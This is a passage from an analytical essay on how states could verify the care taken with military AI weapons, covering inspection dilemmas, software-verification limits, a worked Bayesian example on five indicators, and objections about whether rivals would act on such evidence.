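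A state may refuse inspections because it is hiding a violation or because it fears how a rival would use the access. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count by espionage, but failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspections would reveal its military weaknesses. Iraq later obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it no longer had the weapons, because the regime believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow it.

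Inspections also expose more secrets in some countries than in others. Coe and Vaynman point out that a country with a free press and civilian-run facilities has fewer secrets for inspectors to discover. The same visit would reveal more where the military runs the sites and the government controls the news. If China and the United States both refused observers, China's refusal would be weaker evidence of carelessness, because even a careful China would reveal more by accepting them.

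Evidence about the safety of a military AI system can itself be something an army needs to keep secret. Suppose an honest report shows that a drone recognizes tanks correctly 97 percent of the time in clear weather and 62 percent in fog. An enemy who read it would know to move its tanks in fog. If four out of five trials took place in clear weather, the army could instead publish the average of 90 percent, but that would hide the drone's weakness in fog, which is the fault an ally most needs to know about.

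A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missile but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. Researchers are learning to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept as conclusive.

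Altmann warns that even if an army let inspectors read a drone's control program and they found no autonomous mode, the army could load a different version soon afterward. ICRAC (2018), a group of experts that campaigns for robot arms control, called it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option, and so favored checks after an attack.

Engineers have suggested partial remedies. CSET's *AI Verification* describes fingerprinting the approved software so that inspectors can detect any later change. But a changed fingerprint doesn't show whether engineers repaired a fault or removed a safeguard, so an army that updates its drones every week would need inspectors every week. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses special chips that could let states prove that their drones require a human in the loop. A related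 paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), calls this use more speculative because it is hard to ensure that nobody swaps the chip during a conflict.

Careful rules can reduce the conflict but not remove it. Bucknall and colleagues describe the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. The observed country could inspect the aircraft and its sensors beforehand or supply its own aircraft. The host of an AI trial could similarly provide the cameras and let its visitors check them, so that the cameras recorded little beyond what the two sides had agreed on.

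### Reading two countries from five indicators

A rival could use Bayes' rule to combine several kinds of evidence. In an invented example, the rival starts with even odds that each of two countries is careful. It then estimates what share of careful states and what share of careless states would show each indicator, and adjusts the odds accordingly.

| Indicator | Careful states that show it | Careless states that show it | Multiply odds by, if yes | Multiply odds by, if no | Country A | Country B |
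|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test budget keeps pace with new weapons | 80% | 40% | 2 | 1/3 | Yes | Unknown |
| Test staff keeps pace with new weapons | 80% | 40% | 2 | 1/3 | Yes | Unknown |
| Government publishes counts of reviews and waivers | 40% | 20% | 2 | 3/4 | Yes | No |
| Army grounds a weapon after a serious mistake | 75% | 25% | 3 | 1/3 | No | Yes |
| Recovered weapons have the controls that policy promises | 80% | 40% | 2 | 1/3 | No | Yes |

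Country A scores well on what it publishes but badly on what it does in the field. Multiplying its five results gives odds of 8 to 9, or a 47 percent chance that it is careful. Country B publishes almost nothing, so the rival leaves out the two unknown indicators. Multiplying the other three gives odds of 9 to 2, or an 82 percent chance that it is careful.

This calculation treats every indicator as separate evidence, but some of them overlap. Country A's test budget and test staff probably reflect a single spending decision, and counting them as one indicator lowers the chance that its program is careful to 31 percent. If the government publishes its review counts only because it publishes everything, that indicator may add no evidence, and leaving it out as well lowers the figure to 18 percent.

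Country B's results may overlap too. The controls in its recovered drones could be the repair that engineers made while the drones were grounded. If the rival counts the two indicators as one, with a factor of 3, the chance that B is careful falls from 82 to 69 percent. If the drones disappeared only because the factory had run out of parts, their absence is not evidence that B is careful, and the chance is 60 percent based on the controls alone.

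Country B still comes out ahead, but the comparison may be unfair to Country A, whose mistakes are more likely to become public. The percentages in the table are also guesses, and a real rival's would be too. If 70 percent of careless states built in the promised controls, finding them would multiply the odds that a state is careful by only 1.14. The exercise is most useful for showing the rival which facts the conclusion depends on, and therefore what to look for next.

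### Would a rival act on the evidence?

Some rivals may not want to be reassured. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that China and Russia do not want stability as the United States defines it, and that this makes meaningful arms control impossible. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that asking how to verify a deal makes sense only once both sides are open to one in principle.

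This is a serious objection to observers and sealed records, which need cooperation. It applies less to budgets and wreckage, because a rival studies those for its own benefit. A general who wrongly assumes the drones across the border are unreliable will make worse plans. Hostile governments can also share an interest in preventing accidents, as the Americans and Soviets did with nuclear weapons.

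The evidence doesn't have to produce complete trust. Patell and Guest, writing about restraint rather than safety, point out that raising an adversary's confidence may be enough to prevent extreme action. A leader who gains politically from calling the other country reckless might keep saying so in public while privately believing the evidence.

Another objection is that careless states will copy whatever careful states do. They have already copied the vocabulary. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) finds that the United States, Britain, India and China use similar terms for the principles of military AI but will probably put them into practice differently. Practice is harder to copy than wording. A state that hired testers, grounded faulty weapons and repaired its drones in order to look careful would have become careful. The greater danger is that a state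 will keep one well-tested weapon to show visitors, so it matters who chooses the weapon and the test.

Rivals may also care much more about what a weapon can do than about how safe it is. Miotto suggests that if a country sent AI-guided drones to patrol its border, its neighbors might worry more about why it sent them than about whether the software worked. But if a drone crossed the border, the neighbors would have to consider both questions to decide whether the intrusion was an attack or a malfunction.

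Whether a person or an AI made the mistake may also matter. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts are less inclined to escalate after a human error, such as accidentally shooting down an aircraft, than after an error by an AI-directed system. A government that could prove a person made the decision might therefore face less retaliation.

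Evidence of care could sometimes make a rival more reckless. If the rival learned that a competitor's new drone was two years away because of thorough testing, it might skip its own tests to field one first. A careful state therefore has good reason to show its weapons are reliable, but less reason to publish its schedule.
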